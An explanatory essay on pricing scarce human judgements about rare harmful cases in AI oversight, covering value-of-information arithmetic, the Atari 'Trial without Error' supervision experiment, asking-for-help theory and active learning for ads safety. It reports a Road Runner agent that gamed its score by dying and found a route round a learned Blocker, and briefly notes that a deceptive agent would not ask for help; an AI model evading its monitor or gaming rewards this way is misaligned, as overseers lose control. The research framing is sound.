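# Pricing scarce human feedback on rare situations in AI oversight

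## What one human judgement on a rare case is worth

People supply much of the information that developers use to train and supervise AI systems. Developers pay *labellers* to produce labels, usually for training or testing a model. A *label* is a recorded human judgement on one example, such as "harmful" or "answer A is better". In a preference comparison, a labeller reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, and the model is then trained to give answers more like the ones people pick. *Reviewers* check a system's output or proposed action before or after it takes effect, for instance by approving a command that an AI agent is about to run. Testers try to provoke failures before release, and somebody then has to decide whether each result counts as a failure.

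Nearly everything these people look at is ordinary. The judgements that matter most for safety concern *rare cases*, situations that a system seldom meets but where a mistake would do serious harm. Their share of all cases is the *base rate*, π. The *rarity ratio*, R = 1/π, is the average number of cases one must look at to find one rare case. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages to its chatbot carry possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.05% carry signs of suicidal thinking or intent. R is 10,000 for psychosis or mania and 2,000 for suicidal thinking or intent. OpenAI warned that, because these events are so uncommon, small differences in measurement can change the figures considerably.

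Rare cases are less rare among the actions of AI agents, at least by one crude measure. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single steps such as running code or sending an email) from agents built by the company's customers. A human appeared to be in the loop for 73% of the calls, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, so R is 125 for irreversible steps. Anthropic's own model classified the calls from limited context. Many irreversible steps do no harm, so R for the harmful ones must be higher.

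Decision theory offers a way to compute what a scarce human judgement is worth. Judgements on rare cases are sometimes worth a lot, but the computed value of a single judgement on a very rare case is often zero.

### The value of information

The method dates from the 1960s. Raiffa and Schlaifer, in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, brought the value of information into the analysis of sampling problems. In his 1966 paper "Information Value Theory", Ronald Howard considered a builder who is about to submit a sealed bid and could pay a spy to reveal the lowest rival bid. The builder should pay at most the expected profit with the spy's report minus the expected profit without it, where expected profit is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

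Stated in losses, the definition is:

*value of information = expected loss of the best action without the judgement − expected loss of the best action with it*

This is the gain before subtracting what the information costs. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021) give the same definition in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, a tutorial for epidemiologists, and stress its main consequence, that information has value only if it changes the decision. Their example is a clean-air policy that a government will adopt if it expects the policy to avert more than 500 strokes. If the current estimate and the true number are both below 500, learning the true number gains nothing, however wrong the estimate was.

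Jackson and colleagues also distinguish between the value of *perfect* information, which is what the decision-maker would gain by learning the truth exactly, and the value of *sample* information, which is what they would gain from one particular, imperfect study. The value of perfect information is an upper bound on the value of any research. A reviewer's verdict provides sample information, and the sample is very small.

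### A worked example

Suppose an AI agent proposes an action that is harmful with probability 0.01. Allowing a harmful action costs $100,000, blocking a harmless one costs $2,000 in lost work, and the other two outcomes cost nothing. For an operator with nobody to ask, allowing the action is cheaper, because its expected loss is 0.01 × $100,000 = $1,000, compared with 0.99 × $2,000 = $1,980 for blocking it.

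Now add a reviewer who catches 70% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. A *miss* is a rare case that the reviewer judges ordinary, and a *false alarm* is an ordinary case that the reviewer judges to be of the rare kind. If the operator blocks whatever the reviewer flags, the expected loss has two parts:

- misses: 0.01 × 0.30 × $100,000 = $300
- false alarms: 0.99 × 0.05 × $2,000 = $99

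The total loss is $399, so the review is worth $1,000 − $399 = $601. If the reviewer missed 51% of the harm, with the same false alarms, the loss would be $609 and the review would be worth $391, about a third less.

More generally, write *d* for the share of harm that the reviewer catches, *f* for the false-alarm rate, *H* for the cost of allowing harm and *B* for the cost of blocking harmless work. As long as the operator would otherwise allow the action, one judgement is worth

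*π × d × H − (1 − π) × f × B*

or zero if that comes out negative, because the operator can always ignore the reviewer. The positive term is the harm caught and the negative term is the good work stopped.

### When harm is a hundred times rarer

If the probability of harm is 0.0001 and everything else stays the same, allowing the action costs $10 on average. (OpenAI estimates that the same share of messages contain possible signs of psychosis or mania.) Blocking the action whenever the reviewer flags it costs about ten times as much, with $3 from misses and almost exactly $100 from false alarms. The operator therefore does better to allow the action whatever the reviewer says, so the reviewer's judgement is worth nothing because it wouldn't change the decision.

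A single flag falls far short of justifying a block. The reviewer flags 70% of harmful actions and 5% of harmless ones, so by Bayes' rule each flag multiplies the odds of harm by 14. Blocking becomes the cheaper choice once the odds pass $2,000 to $100,000, or 1 to 50. The odds start at 1 to 9,999, and one flag raises them to about 1 to 714. A second flag, from a reviewer whose errors are independent, raises them to about 1 to 51, just short of that threshold. A third independent flag raises them to roughly 1 to 3.6, which is enough to justify blocking.

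For the same reviewer and the same costs, the value of one judgement varies with the base rate as follows.

| Base rate π | Rarity ratio R | Expected loss, no reviewer | Expected loss, blocking every flag | Value of one judgement | Value of perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | $1,900 | $1,595 | $305 | $1,900 |
| 0.02 | 50 | $1,960 | $698 | $1,262 | $1,960 |
| 0.01 | 100 | $1,000 | $399 | $601 | $1,000 |
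| 0.001 | 1,000 | $100 | $130 | $0 | $100 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | $10 | $103 | $0 | $10 |

The value of one judgement peaks at a base rate of about 2%, where the operator is least sure whether to block. It falls to zero once R passes roughly 700. It is also zero at the other end, above a base rate of about 6%, because there the operator blocks by default and one "harmless" verdict is too weak to change that.

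Rarity also changes which of the reviewer's errors matter. For very rare cases, the value of a review depends almost entirely on avoiding false alarms. At a base rate of 0.01, catching one more percentage point of harm adds $10 to that value, and one more percentage point of false alarms subtracts about $20. At 0.0001, the extra point of harm caught adds only $0.10, while the extra point of false alarms still subtracts $20.

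Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz described the general form of this result in 1984. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, explains it geometrically. With a finite list of actions, each action is best over a whole region of beliefs. A decision-maker whose belief is inside one region gains nothing from information that moves it only a little, because the same action stays best. Whitmeyer also shows that even a small amount of information has positive value if the decision-maker can choose its form and we measure its amount by how far it moves beliefs on average. It is then efficient to buy evidence that usually leaves the belief almost unchanged but occasionally moves it a long way.

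Human review can come close to that form. In the example, the operator could ask one reviewer about every action, a second only if the first raises a flag, and a third only if both do. Since flags are uncommon, this takes about 1.05 judgements per action. It catches 34% of the harm, blocks one harmless action in 8,000, and cuts the expected loss from $10 to $6.82. The plan is therefore worth $3.18 per action, although the first judgement on its own is worth nothing. This result depends heavily on reviewers making errors independently, and people who look at the same misleading case tend to make the same mistake.

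### Expertise that changes nothing

The example may be contrived, and real experts might move beliefs far enough to avoid the problem. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) tested this with radiologists in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*. They used a model that reads chest X-rays, five board-certified radiologists, 500 images and five conditions, such as an enlarged heart. For each of the 25 pairings of a radiologist with a condition, they estimated how much the radiologist's reading improved the model's prediction and, separately, how much it improved the choice of action.

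On average, the radiologists' readings substantially improved the model's predictions, which shows that they knew things the model did not. Whether that knowledge improved decisions depended on how the two kinds of error were weighted. When false positives and false negatives were weighted equally, the readings that improved predictions more also tended to improve decisions more, in all 25 pairings. When a false positive was weighted five times as heavily as a false negative, the reading had no decision value in 18 of the 25. Shah and colleagues also examined the tenth of cases where reader and model disagreed most, which are the ones a manager would naturally send for review. With the same five-to-one weighting, the reading had no decision value in 97.4% of them.

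Shah and colleagues chose how heavily to weight each kind of error, estimated the updated beliefs with a fitted regression, and took the majority view of the other four radiologists as the truth, so these percentages don't measure how much review hospitals waste. They also ran the reverse case, where a missed disease counted five times as much as a false positive, which is closer to how people usually think about safety. In that case, only 28.3% of the strongest disagreements were worthless. Giving misses more weight therefore doesn't make human review pointless, and if anything it lowers the probability needed to justify acting on a flag. The problem in the worked example is that the base rate has fallen much further than that threshold.

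### Accuracy, stakes and reuse

Rarity by itself makes a label less valuable, because it reduces the expected harm that a judgement could prevent. Higher stakes, better accuracy or reuse can make up for this.

*Stakes.* If the base rate stays at 0.0001 and the cost of harm rises a hundredfold, to $10 million, the expected loss without review is again $1,000. One flag is then enough to justify blocking, and the judgement is worth about $600, almost the same as when harm was a hundred times more common and cost a hundredth as much. The intuition that judgements on rare cases are valuable applies to cases that are also very harmful, and it holds only if the harm grows about as fast as the frequency falls.

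*Accuracy.* A flag from a reviewer with the same 70% catch rate but a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 would multiply the odds of harm by 700, and that reviewer's verdict would be worth $5 at a base rate of 0.0001. Real experts may be much less accurate. OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to score more than 1,800 model responses in serious mental health situations, and they agreed with each other 71 to 77% of the time. If there is a right answer, and if the clinicians err independently and equally often in both directions, that level of agreement implies that each is right about 82 to 87% of the time. A flag from such a judge multiplies the odds by around five or six, well below the 14 in the example. The comparison is loose because the clinicians were scoring responses to difficult conversations, not picking rare messages out of ordinary traffic, but it suggests the example's reviewer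 is not unfairly weak.

A human judgement is worth more when it can be reused across similar actions. Perfect knowledge about one action with a 0.0001 chance of harm is worth $10. If 10,000 such actions are either all harmful or all harmless, one perfect answer settles them all and is worth $100,000. Health economists routinely multiply the value per person by the number of people affected. *The cost-effectiveness of a theory-based online health behaviour intervention*, an evaluation of a programme for new university students in the UK, put the value of perfect information at £39 per person. That came to £18.3 million in the first year for the 464,891 people who started university in 2012.

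Reuse multiplies a judgement's value, so it adds nothing when the judgement is too weak to change the decision. One flag from the 70% reviewer is worth zero whether it covers one action or 10,000. The plan with up to three reviewers is worth $3.18 on a single action but about $31,800 when its verdict covers 10,000, so a buyer can afford a more accurate judgement, through a longer investigation or a better expert.

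Developers collect many labels to measure how well a system performs, not to decide on a particular action. Jackson and colleagues treat this as an estimation problem, in which the value of information is the reduction in the variance of the estimate. Someone must still decide how much a given reduction is worth in money. In estimation too, an extra label is worth more on some tasks than on others. Ye and Lyu (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, divided a shared budget for human checks among tasks according to their importance, the cost of a label and how unreliable the AI's predictions turned out to be. They matched the error of an even split with up to 22.7% fewer human labels in one comparison and up to 4.5% fewer in another.

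### Christiano on feedback that is hard to reuse

In AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend, the question goes back in part to early essays by Paul Christiano. His *Efficient feedback*, written for Arbital, a site that hosted explanatory articles, contrasts feedback on a system's own behaviour with image classification, where developers label a set of pictures once and train many models on it. Feedback on behaviour is harder to reuse. If people score the answers of one question-answering system, another system will give different answers, and so will the same system after more training, so the developer has to keep paying for new scores. Christiano thought this expense was already a serious obstacle to research on controlling AI.

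Most of the remedies in that essay get more use out of each judgement. One is to train an evaluator, now called a reward model, to predict the score a person would give, and let it do most of the scoring. Christiano also saw an advantage in having people compare answers instead of grading them, because comparisons still make sense as the system improves, while an absolute scale needs constant adjustment.

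In the scheme that Christiano called counterfactual oversight, people label a random subset of a system's decisions after it has made them. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* argues that if the system cannot predict which decisions people will label, its training data cannot differ noticeably from the situations it really meets, so good behaviour on the labelled decisions is evidence about the rest. But this scheme also shows most clearly how slowly feedback on rare cases arrives. Arbital's *Handling adversarial errors* calculates that with feedback on 1% of decisions, a system makes 99 bad decisions on average before the one that somebody corrects. At $100,000 each, those 99 would cost $9.9 million. If one decision in 10,000 is a rare case (R = 10,000), people who label 1% of decisions at random will label an average of one rare case per million decisions, and will have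 to label 10,000 decisions to get it.

In *Learning with catastrophes*, Christiano (2016) considers the extreme case of failures so bad that one is too many. He imagines an "oracle", for instance a quality analyst, who can say whether any record of behaviour is catastrophic, even if the events in it never happened. In principle, a developer with unlimited questions could search every possible environment, show the oracle the results, and train the system on each catastrophe until none is left. In practice the search is impossible because the number of environments grows exponentially. Since the oracle makes judging easy, the main difficulty in this setting is finding cases worth judging.

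### Ceiling, floor and price

Discussions of what rare-case feedback is "worth" often confuse three amounts of money. The value to the buyer is a *ceiling*, the most the buyer should pay. The cost of finding and judging the case is a *floor*, below which the supplier loses money. The *price* is what the buyer actually pays.

The ceiling also assumes that the buyer makes the best possible use of the judgement, so a buyer who uses it less well gets less value. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) builds this assumption into its definition and notes that people working with AI often fall short of it, by misreading a signal or giving it too much or too little weight. Shah and colleagues similarly point out that an organisation realises the full value of human review only if it elicits the judgement correctly, updates on it sensibly and then gets its operators to comply.

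The value of a review also depends on whose losses the buyer counts. In the original example, the base rate is 0.01 and a review is worth $601. If the firm that runs the agent bears only a tenth of the $100,000 loss and strangers bear the rest, the review saves the firm $70 in harm and costs it $99 in blocked work. The firm should therefore pay nothing for the review, even though it is still worth $601 to everyone combined.

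Sellers and buyers can easily set the floor too low by counting only the time spent judging. At $1 a judgement and R of 10,000, coming across one rare case by random search costs $10,000. If labellers miss 30% of the rare cases they see, each recognised case costs about $14,300, and somebody also has to clear about 700 false alarms. Active learning, in which the model or an algorithm chooses which examples people label, is the standard way to cut this search cost, and Kapoor, Horvitz and Basu (2007) already used decision theory to guide the choice in *Selective Supervision*. Developers can also manufacture the cases. OpenAI tests its models on conversations selected as likely to draw out bad responses, and accepts that the resulting error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Even deliberate search has limits, because finding an instance of extremely rare catastrophic behaviour can take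 more computation than testers have, as Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out.

A judgement is not worth buying when the floor is above the ceiling. The plan with up to three reviewers is worth $3.18 per action and needs about 1.05 judgements per action. At $1 a judgement, it leaves a surplus of about $2.13 per action. At $5, it loses money unless the verdicts carry over to other actions. The ceiling also usually falls as the buyer collects more labels, because each new label tends to improve a model less than the one before. Dimitrakakis and Savu-Krohn (2007), in *Cost-minimising strategies for data labelling*, therefore proposed deciding when to stop buying by minimising a single cost that combines the model's expected performance with the total spent on labels.

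Bargaining sets the price between the floor and the ceiling. If many people can supply a judgement, competition pushes its price down towards the cost of producing it, even where a mistake would cost millions. If only one supplier has the cases, the price can rise towards the ceiling. A low price is therefore poor evidence that a judgement has little value, and a high price may reflect only a shortage of people who can give it.

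## An Atari experiment that priced human supervision of rare accidents

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties, so it normally has to cause an accident, often many times, before it learns to avoid it. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) studied whether a human supervisor could get an agent through training without a single accident. They also worked out how many hours a person would have to watch to collect labels on such rare accidents.

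### Blocking moves by hand

The agents played three Atari games. No outcome in these games does real harm, so the researchers chose one in each to treat as a catastrophe. In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen; in Space Invaders, shooting one's own defensive barriers; and in Road Runner, losing a life on the first level, usually by touching the Coyote. The supervisor could prevent any of these with a correct move at the last moment, so they didn't need to be skilled at the game.

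For about 4.5 hours, one of the researchers supervised the agent by watching every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent was about to make a catastrophic move, the supervisor substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty. The researchers recorded each proposed move and whether the supervisor had blocked it, then used this data to train an image classifier, the "Blocker", to imitate the supervisor's decisions. The Blocker took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training, with the game back at normal speed. Because each miss meant a catastrophe, the researchers set a fairly low threshold for blocking and accepted the resulting false alarms.

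Without supervision, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With supervision, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, supervision cut the death rate by a factor of 50, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

The researchers also tried penalising catastrophic moves without blocking them, but agents trained this way never stopped making them. To find out why, they counted how often a trained Pong agent proposed a catastrophic move. It proposed about one every 80 episodes while it kept learning, and none when they switched learning off and had it always take its top-rated move. This is probably because an agent that avoids accidents stops getting experience of them, and gradually forgets what it learned until it has another one. The Blocker doesn't have this problem, because it retains what it learned from the supervisor, but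 it has to stay on permanently.

The Pong Blocker could also be reused. It stopped every catastrophe by several other agents, including an agent that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

### The failure after 16 million frames

Road Runner was harder partly because an agent can raise its score by dying. If it dies at the right moment, it repeats part of the first level, where it scores more than it would on the second. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, and deaths were uncommon for a long time. After 16 million frames, the death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent. Videos showed the agent running along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the Coyote. The Blocker's training data presumably included little like this, and the human supervisor had stopped watching long before.

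The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames, then retrained the Blocker. The death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, which is 1,900 fewer deaths per million frames. At $20 an hour, this work cost less than $7. The corrections had such a large effect because the Blocker applies what it learns from a label to every later frame. For the same reason, a few careless labels can do a lot of damage, even when the people who designed the experiment do the labelling.

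### The cost formula

The supervisor's time is the time per judgement multiplied by the number of frames judged, and each catastrophic example takes R frames to find. So:

*human time = seconds per judgement × R × number of rare examples needed*

In Pong, each human judgement took 0.8 seconds, one frame in 166 was catastrophic, and the Blocker learned from 120 catastrophic examples. Multiplying 0.8 seconds by 166 and by 120 gives 15,936 seconds of human time, or about 4.4 hours.

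R was 166 while the agent was still playing badly. It rose to around 100,000 after about 200,000 frames, when the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone. If the researchers had started with an agent that already avoided the zone, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days without a break. The table uses an illustrative wage of $20 an hour because actual rates vary widely. Its last row uses 0.1 seconds per judgement, which Saunders and colleagues treat as the limit of human speed.

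| Pong agent | Seconds per judgement | R | Time for 120 rare examples | Total cost | Cost per rare example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.8 | 166 | 4.4 hours | $89 | $0.74 |
| Already avoids the zone | 0.8 | 100,000 | 111 days | $53,333 | $444 |
| Already avoids the zone, fastest possible supervisor | 0.1 | 100,000 | 14 days | $6,667 | $56 |

The $444 pays for about 22 hours of watching Pong, nearly all of it uneventful. The Blocker needs some ordinary frames to learn from, but far fewer than the 12 million this would produce.

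Labelling an agent's remaining failures costs more as the agent becomes safer, and the benefit falls because the Blocker has fewer accidents to prevent. Suppose each accident costs $1,000. With the untrained agent, the $89 dataset pays for itself the first time the Blocker prevents an accident. With the trained agent, the Blocker has to prevent about 53 accidents to recover $53,333, which takes about 5.3 million frames at one attempt per 100,000 frames. If the harm per accident stays the same, the number of frames needed to break even grows with the square of R.

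Pong is also among the easiest environments to supervise. Saunders and colleagues considered a harder game, Montezuma's Revenge, which has many rooms, and treated falling off a ledge as the catastrophe. An agent of that time might have needed 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges, and they estimated that a person would need at least a year to watch them. They concluded that their method would not scale to Atari games like this one, let alone to richer environments.

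The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's and OpenAI's base rates. If a reviewer searches at random, spends a minute on each case and earns $20 an hour, finding one irreversible agent action (R = 125) costs about $42, and finding one message with possible signs of psychosis or mania (R = 10,000) costs about $3,300.

### Lowering each factor

Saunders and colleagues listed several ways to bring the cost down, and most of them act on one factor in the formula.

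An agent can lower R by seeking out accidents. If it explores aggressively at the start, or has practised finding accidents in a simulator, it gives the supervisor more of them per hour. Faster learning can therefore both help and hurt, because the agent reaches all the dangerous places sooner but also stops making mistakes sooner, so the supervisor sees fewer of them.

*Asking selectively would leave fewer frames to judge.* The supervisor could rest while the agent is in familiar territory and return when it is about to enter a new room. Active learning can help with this, but for every new kind of catastrophe, the system must either block the move itself or make sure that the supervisor is watching.

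A Blocker that learns from 12 accidents instead of 120 needs a tenth of the human time. Supervisors could also reduce the number of examples needed by explaining what made a move catastrophic, instead of only marking it. Each judgement would then take longer, so this saves time overall only if the number of examples falls by a larger factor than the time per judgement rises.

They also suggested agents that learn a model of their environment and use it to predict accidents without causing them. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried a version of this at DeepMind in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. Contractors explored a simple 3D world, collecting apples and trying not to fall off the edge, and the researchers trained a simulator on the recordings. People then scored short clips of simulated behaviour. The first clips were random. The researchers generated later clips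 that the current reward model scored especially high or low, because these were likely to reveal its mistakes.

In the cliff-edge version of the task, training this way led to 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than standard reinforcement learning, and most of the remaining ones were mistakes the contractors made while exploring. The scoring took 10 person-hours, but the exploration took 160. The approach largely removes the need to wait for accidents, but it requires a simulator good enough to generate them. That might be worthwhile for Pong. It is much less clear for accidents that depend on how people react, which Saunders and colleagues considered infeasible to simulate accurately in many tasks.

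*Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) combined a learned model with a Blocker. The system simulates several steps ahead and intervenes if the Blocker predicts a catastrophe at any of them. This matters for accidents that no last-moment correction can prevent, such as hitting a barrier at high speed. The Atari experiment had left out such accidents. On five simulated control tasks, the system had fewer catastrophes than the comparison methods, including an adapted version of the 2017 scheme.

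### Agents that ask for help

Researchers have since developed a mathematical theory of selective asking. Saunders pointed towards it in an interview, *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020). He said that if an agent meets some situations only late in training, either a person has to watch the whole time or the system has to detect new situations and bring the person back. The Road Runner agent waiting in its corner was one such situation.

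Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, asked when such a system can come with a guarantee. In their model, an agent faces a long series of situations. In each one, it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action has a probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's chance of surviving the whole run is the product of these probabilities. An agent that is 99.99% safe at each step therefore has only a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 steps. The agent's *regret* is the mentor's chance of surviving the whole run minus the agent's.

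Their first result is that if the mentor's behaviour can be arbitrarily complicated, then in the worst case any agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections and sets the correct action in each independently. The agent therefore learns nothing about one section from an answer about another, and if it seldom asks, it has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but over a long run these risks add up until a catastrophe is almost certain.

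The positive result applies when the mentor's behaviour is simple enough that an ordinary learning algorithm could learn it if mistakes were harmless. (Formally, the set of policies the mentor might follow must have finite Littlestone dimension, or finite VC dimension with situations that are not too concentrated. Both dimensions measure how hard a set of policies is to learn.) In that case there is an algorithm for which the regret and the share of steps spent asking *both* go to zero as the run gets longer. It works roughly like this:

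1. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action, based on the mentor's earlier answers.
2. The agent finds the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor chose that action.
3. If the two situations are close enough, the agent acts. If not, it asks the mentor, does what the mentor does, and remembers the answer.

The agent also occasionally asks the mentor at random, to keep improving the learning algorithm. The algorithm limits how often the agent departs from what the mentor would do, and the similarity check limits how much harm each departure can do, because the mentor has already chosen the same action in a similar situation.

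This first guarantee covers only safety, not whether the agent gets useful work done. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended it to agents that must also earn reward, in environments where some actions have permanent effects and nobody can reset the agent to the start. The average gap per step between the mentor's reward and the agent's goes to zero, and so does the rate at which the agent asks for help.

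If this worked in practice, it would remove R from the cost formula. The number of questions would depend on how varied the agent's situations are, not on how rare accidents are. Supervising a well-trained Pong agent would then take few questions, because nearly every frame resembles one the agent has seen before.

### Whether the assumptions hold

Variety in situations can increase the need for human feedback as much as rarity does. In the extended theorem, the bound on how often the agent asks for help over T steps shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), where *n* is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. Leaving out constants, that comes to about 3% of steps in a run of a million when *n* is 1, and about 53% when *n* is 10. When *n* is 10, halving the bound takes a run about four million times as long. An agent that works with images or text would need far more than ten numbers.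 These are worst-case bounds, and a real agent might ask much less, particularly if it starts with existing data. But Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use.

Both theorems also assume *local generalization*, meaning that an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. For example, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray plausibly carries about the same cancer risk as a 3.1 mm spot. If the risk jumps at exactly 3 mm, the agent needs a measure of similarity that places the two spots far apart. The theorems assume that the agent can compute such distances perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody has one.

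This looks like the weakest assumption, and experiments in the video game CoinRun support that view. During training the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learns to run right. When the researchers move the coin, the agent runs past it. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Plaut (2024) found that asking for help improved performance, but that methods based on the agent's internal state asked only after the agent had already gone wrong. The internal state did not seem to represent the coin at all, so the agent had no way to notice that the coin had moved.

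Plaut describes later experiments in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*. Several sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar situations did no better than deciding at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask for help. One of the two best methods asked with a fixed probability at every step. This works in CoinRun because a lost agent takes longer to finish and so has more chances to ask. The method would be of little use where the first wrong move does the harm.

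Language-model agents have had similar trouble. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) gives agents tasks with necessary information missing and measures whether they ask for it. Leading models in April 2026 completed 75 to 89% of the tasks when they had all the information, but 4 to 24% when they had to decide whether to ask. The benchmark penalises needless questions as well as missing ones, so an agent can't do well by asking about everything. Training a mid-sized model on that score improved both its questions and its results, including on kinds of task outside its training. Developers therefore seem able to train agents to ask well, which is more encouraging than the CoinRun result. But a rare danger may be harder for an agent to notice than missing information, which usually leaves a visible gap in the task.

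The theorems also require a mentor who is always available, answers before the agent acts, and is almost always safe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if no such mentor exists for a high-stakes application, it may be better not to build it. Plaut accepts that commercial pressure may lead companies to deploy such agents anyway, and has also studied agents without a mentor. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) shows that these agents can still learn safely by declining to act in situations too far from what they know. That guarantee, too, is mostly meaningful when a few numbers are enough to describe a situation.

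A deceptive agent also would not ask for help when it should. Plaut acknowledges this, and presents asking for help as part of how developers train an agent, not as a way to catch one that is already working against them.

In robotics, people still do most of the monitoring. *UniIntervene++* (2026), a system for training physical robots, uses a second learned agent to decide when to step in and what to do instead. Its developers note that earlier systems generally left both decisions to a human operator, and their own system still lets a human take over as a backstop.

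## Choosing which examples experts label: ads safety and chatbot preferences

In active learning, the developer usually starts with a large pool of unlabelled examples, has people label a few, trains a model on them, uses the model to choose the next batch, and repeats. In the Atari experiment, the supervisor judged frames in the order they came, so human time rose in proportion to R. Choosing which examples people label can make human time depend less on R, but only after somebody has found the first few rare cases.

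### How an algorithm chooses

In the textbook example, every ad has a score between 0 and 1, and an ad breaks the rules if its score is above some unknown threshold. If the developer labels randomly chosen ads, locating the threshold to within 0.001 takes about 1,000 labels, because the labelled ads have to be about 0.001 apart. A developer who can choose which ads to label starts with one at 0.5. If that ad is acceptable, the threshold must be higher, so the developer next labels an ad at 0.75. Each label halves the remaining range, so ten labels shrink it to 1/1,024.

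This best case requires every label to be correct. One wrong answer sends the search into the wrong half, and later labels can't correct the mistake. An expert who is right 90% of the time gets all ten answers right only 35% of the time, so in practice the developer has to repeat questions.

Real ads don't lie on a line, so developers use rules of thumb. *Uncertainty sampling* picks the examples for which the model's prediction is closest to 50%. This can waste labels on ambiguous examples. If experts would split evenly on an ad, a prediction of 50% is correct, and one more label improves the model very little.

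Disagreement between models is a better guide here. The developer trains several models on the same labels and picks the examples on which their predictions differ. In robotics, Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, score each possible question this way:

*information gain = uncertainty of the averaged prediction − average uncertainty of the separate predictions*

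Suppose there are two models and uncertainty is measured in bits, so a 50% prediction has one bit of uncertainty. If both models predict 50%, the gain is zero. If one predicts 95% and the other 5%, the average is still 50%, but each model is fairly sure, and the gain is about 0.71 bits. At least one of the models is badly wrong about this example, and a label will help show which.

Either rule can fill a batch with near-copies of the same example. In a synthetic test in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026), 40 of 100 comparisons were close calls that nearly all depended on the same feature, and the other 60 were easy but depended on many different features. Uncertainty sampling concentrated on the close calls, which left the model uncertain about many of the easy ones, and it did much worse than every other method, including random choice. Developers therefore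 often require the chosen examples to be diverse as well. *Introducing GIST* (Zadimoghaddam and Fahrbach, 2026) presents an algorithm for choosing a subset of data that is both useful and varied, with a mathematical guarantee on the quality of the result.

### Before the first rare case

All of these rules need a model that can already roughly recognize the target cases. A model trained without any forbidden ads will confidently predict that every ad is acceptable, leaving no uncertain cases to send to experts. The computer scientist Sanjoy Dasgupta showed in 2005 that when one class is very rare, active learning can need about as many labels as random sampling.

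To see why, suppose instead that the forbidden ads fill an interval only 0.001 wide, which could be anywhere on the line. If the ad at 0.5 is acceptable, the developer still doesn't know which half to search, because the label rules out only a tiny region around 0.5. Labelling ads at random takes 1,000 labels on average to find the first forbidden one, and about 3,000 to find one with 95% probability. After 1,000 labels, there is still a 37% chance of having found none. Labelling ads at evenly spaced points still takes about 500 labels on average and 1,000 at worst.

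After the first find, ten more labels on each side locate the edges of the interval to within about a millionth. So active learning needs few labels to learn the exact boundary of a known kind of rare case, but it does little to reduce the number needed to discover a new kind.

Developers partly get around this by using what they already know. Suppose that one ad in 1,000 is forbidden, and that a crude filter flags 2% of all ads and catches 60% of the forbidden ones. One flagged ad in 33 is then forbidden, so experts who label flagged ads find far more forbidden ones than they would by labelling ads at random. But only one in 2,450 of the remaining ads is forbidden, and the forbidden ads the filter misses include every kind that nobody thought to look for.

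### Google's ads-safety experiment

Google uses a language model as the filter. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe how Google Ads trains models to recognise ads that violate its policies. Their running example is clickbait, which makes up less than 1% of ads in ordinary traffic, so R is above 100. The process is a loop:

1. A language model reads a description of clickbait and labels a large set of ads as clickbait or benign. Nobody has trained it for this task yet, and it misses a lot of clickbait.
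2. An algorithm groups similar ads together, separately for each of the two labels, and looks for places where a clickbait group overlaps a benign group.
3. Within each overlap, it finds pairs of ads that are very similar but have different labels. If there are too many for the experts to review, it favours pairs that cover more of the variety of ads.
4. Experts label these ads. Some of their labels, chosen at random, go into training the model, and the rest go into testing it.
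5. The retrained model goes through the loop again, until it agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, or stops improving.

The model is probably uncertain in the overlaps, as it is at the midpoint in the line example. Choosing examples from many overlaps also keeps them diverse.

Google has no answer key, because even policy experts disagree about some ads. It therefore measures agreement, using a statistic called Cohen's kappa that discounts the agreement two people would reach by chance:

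*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

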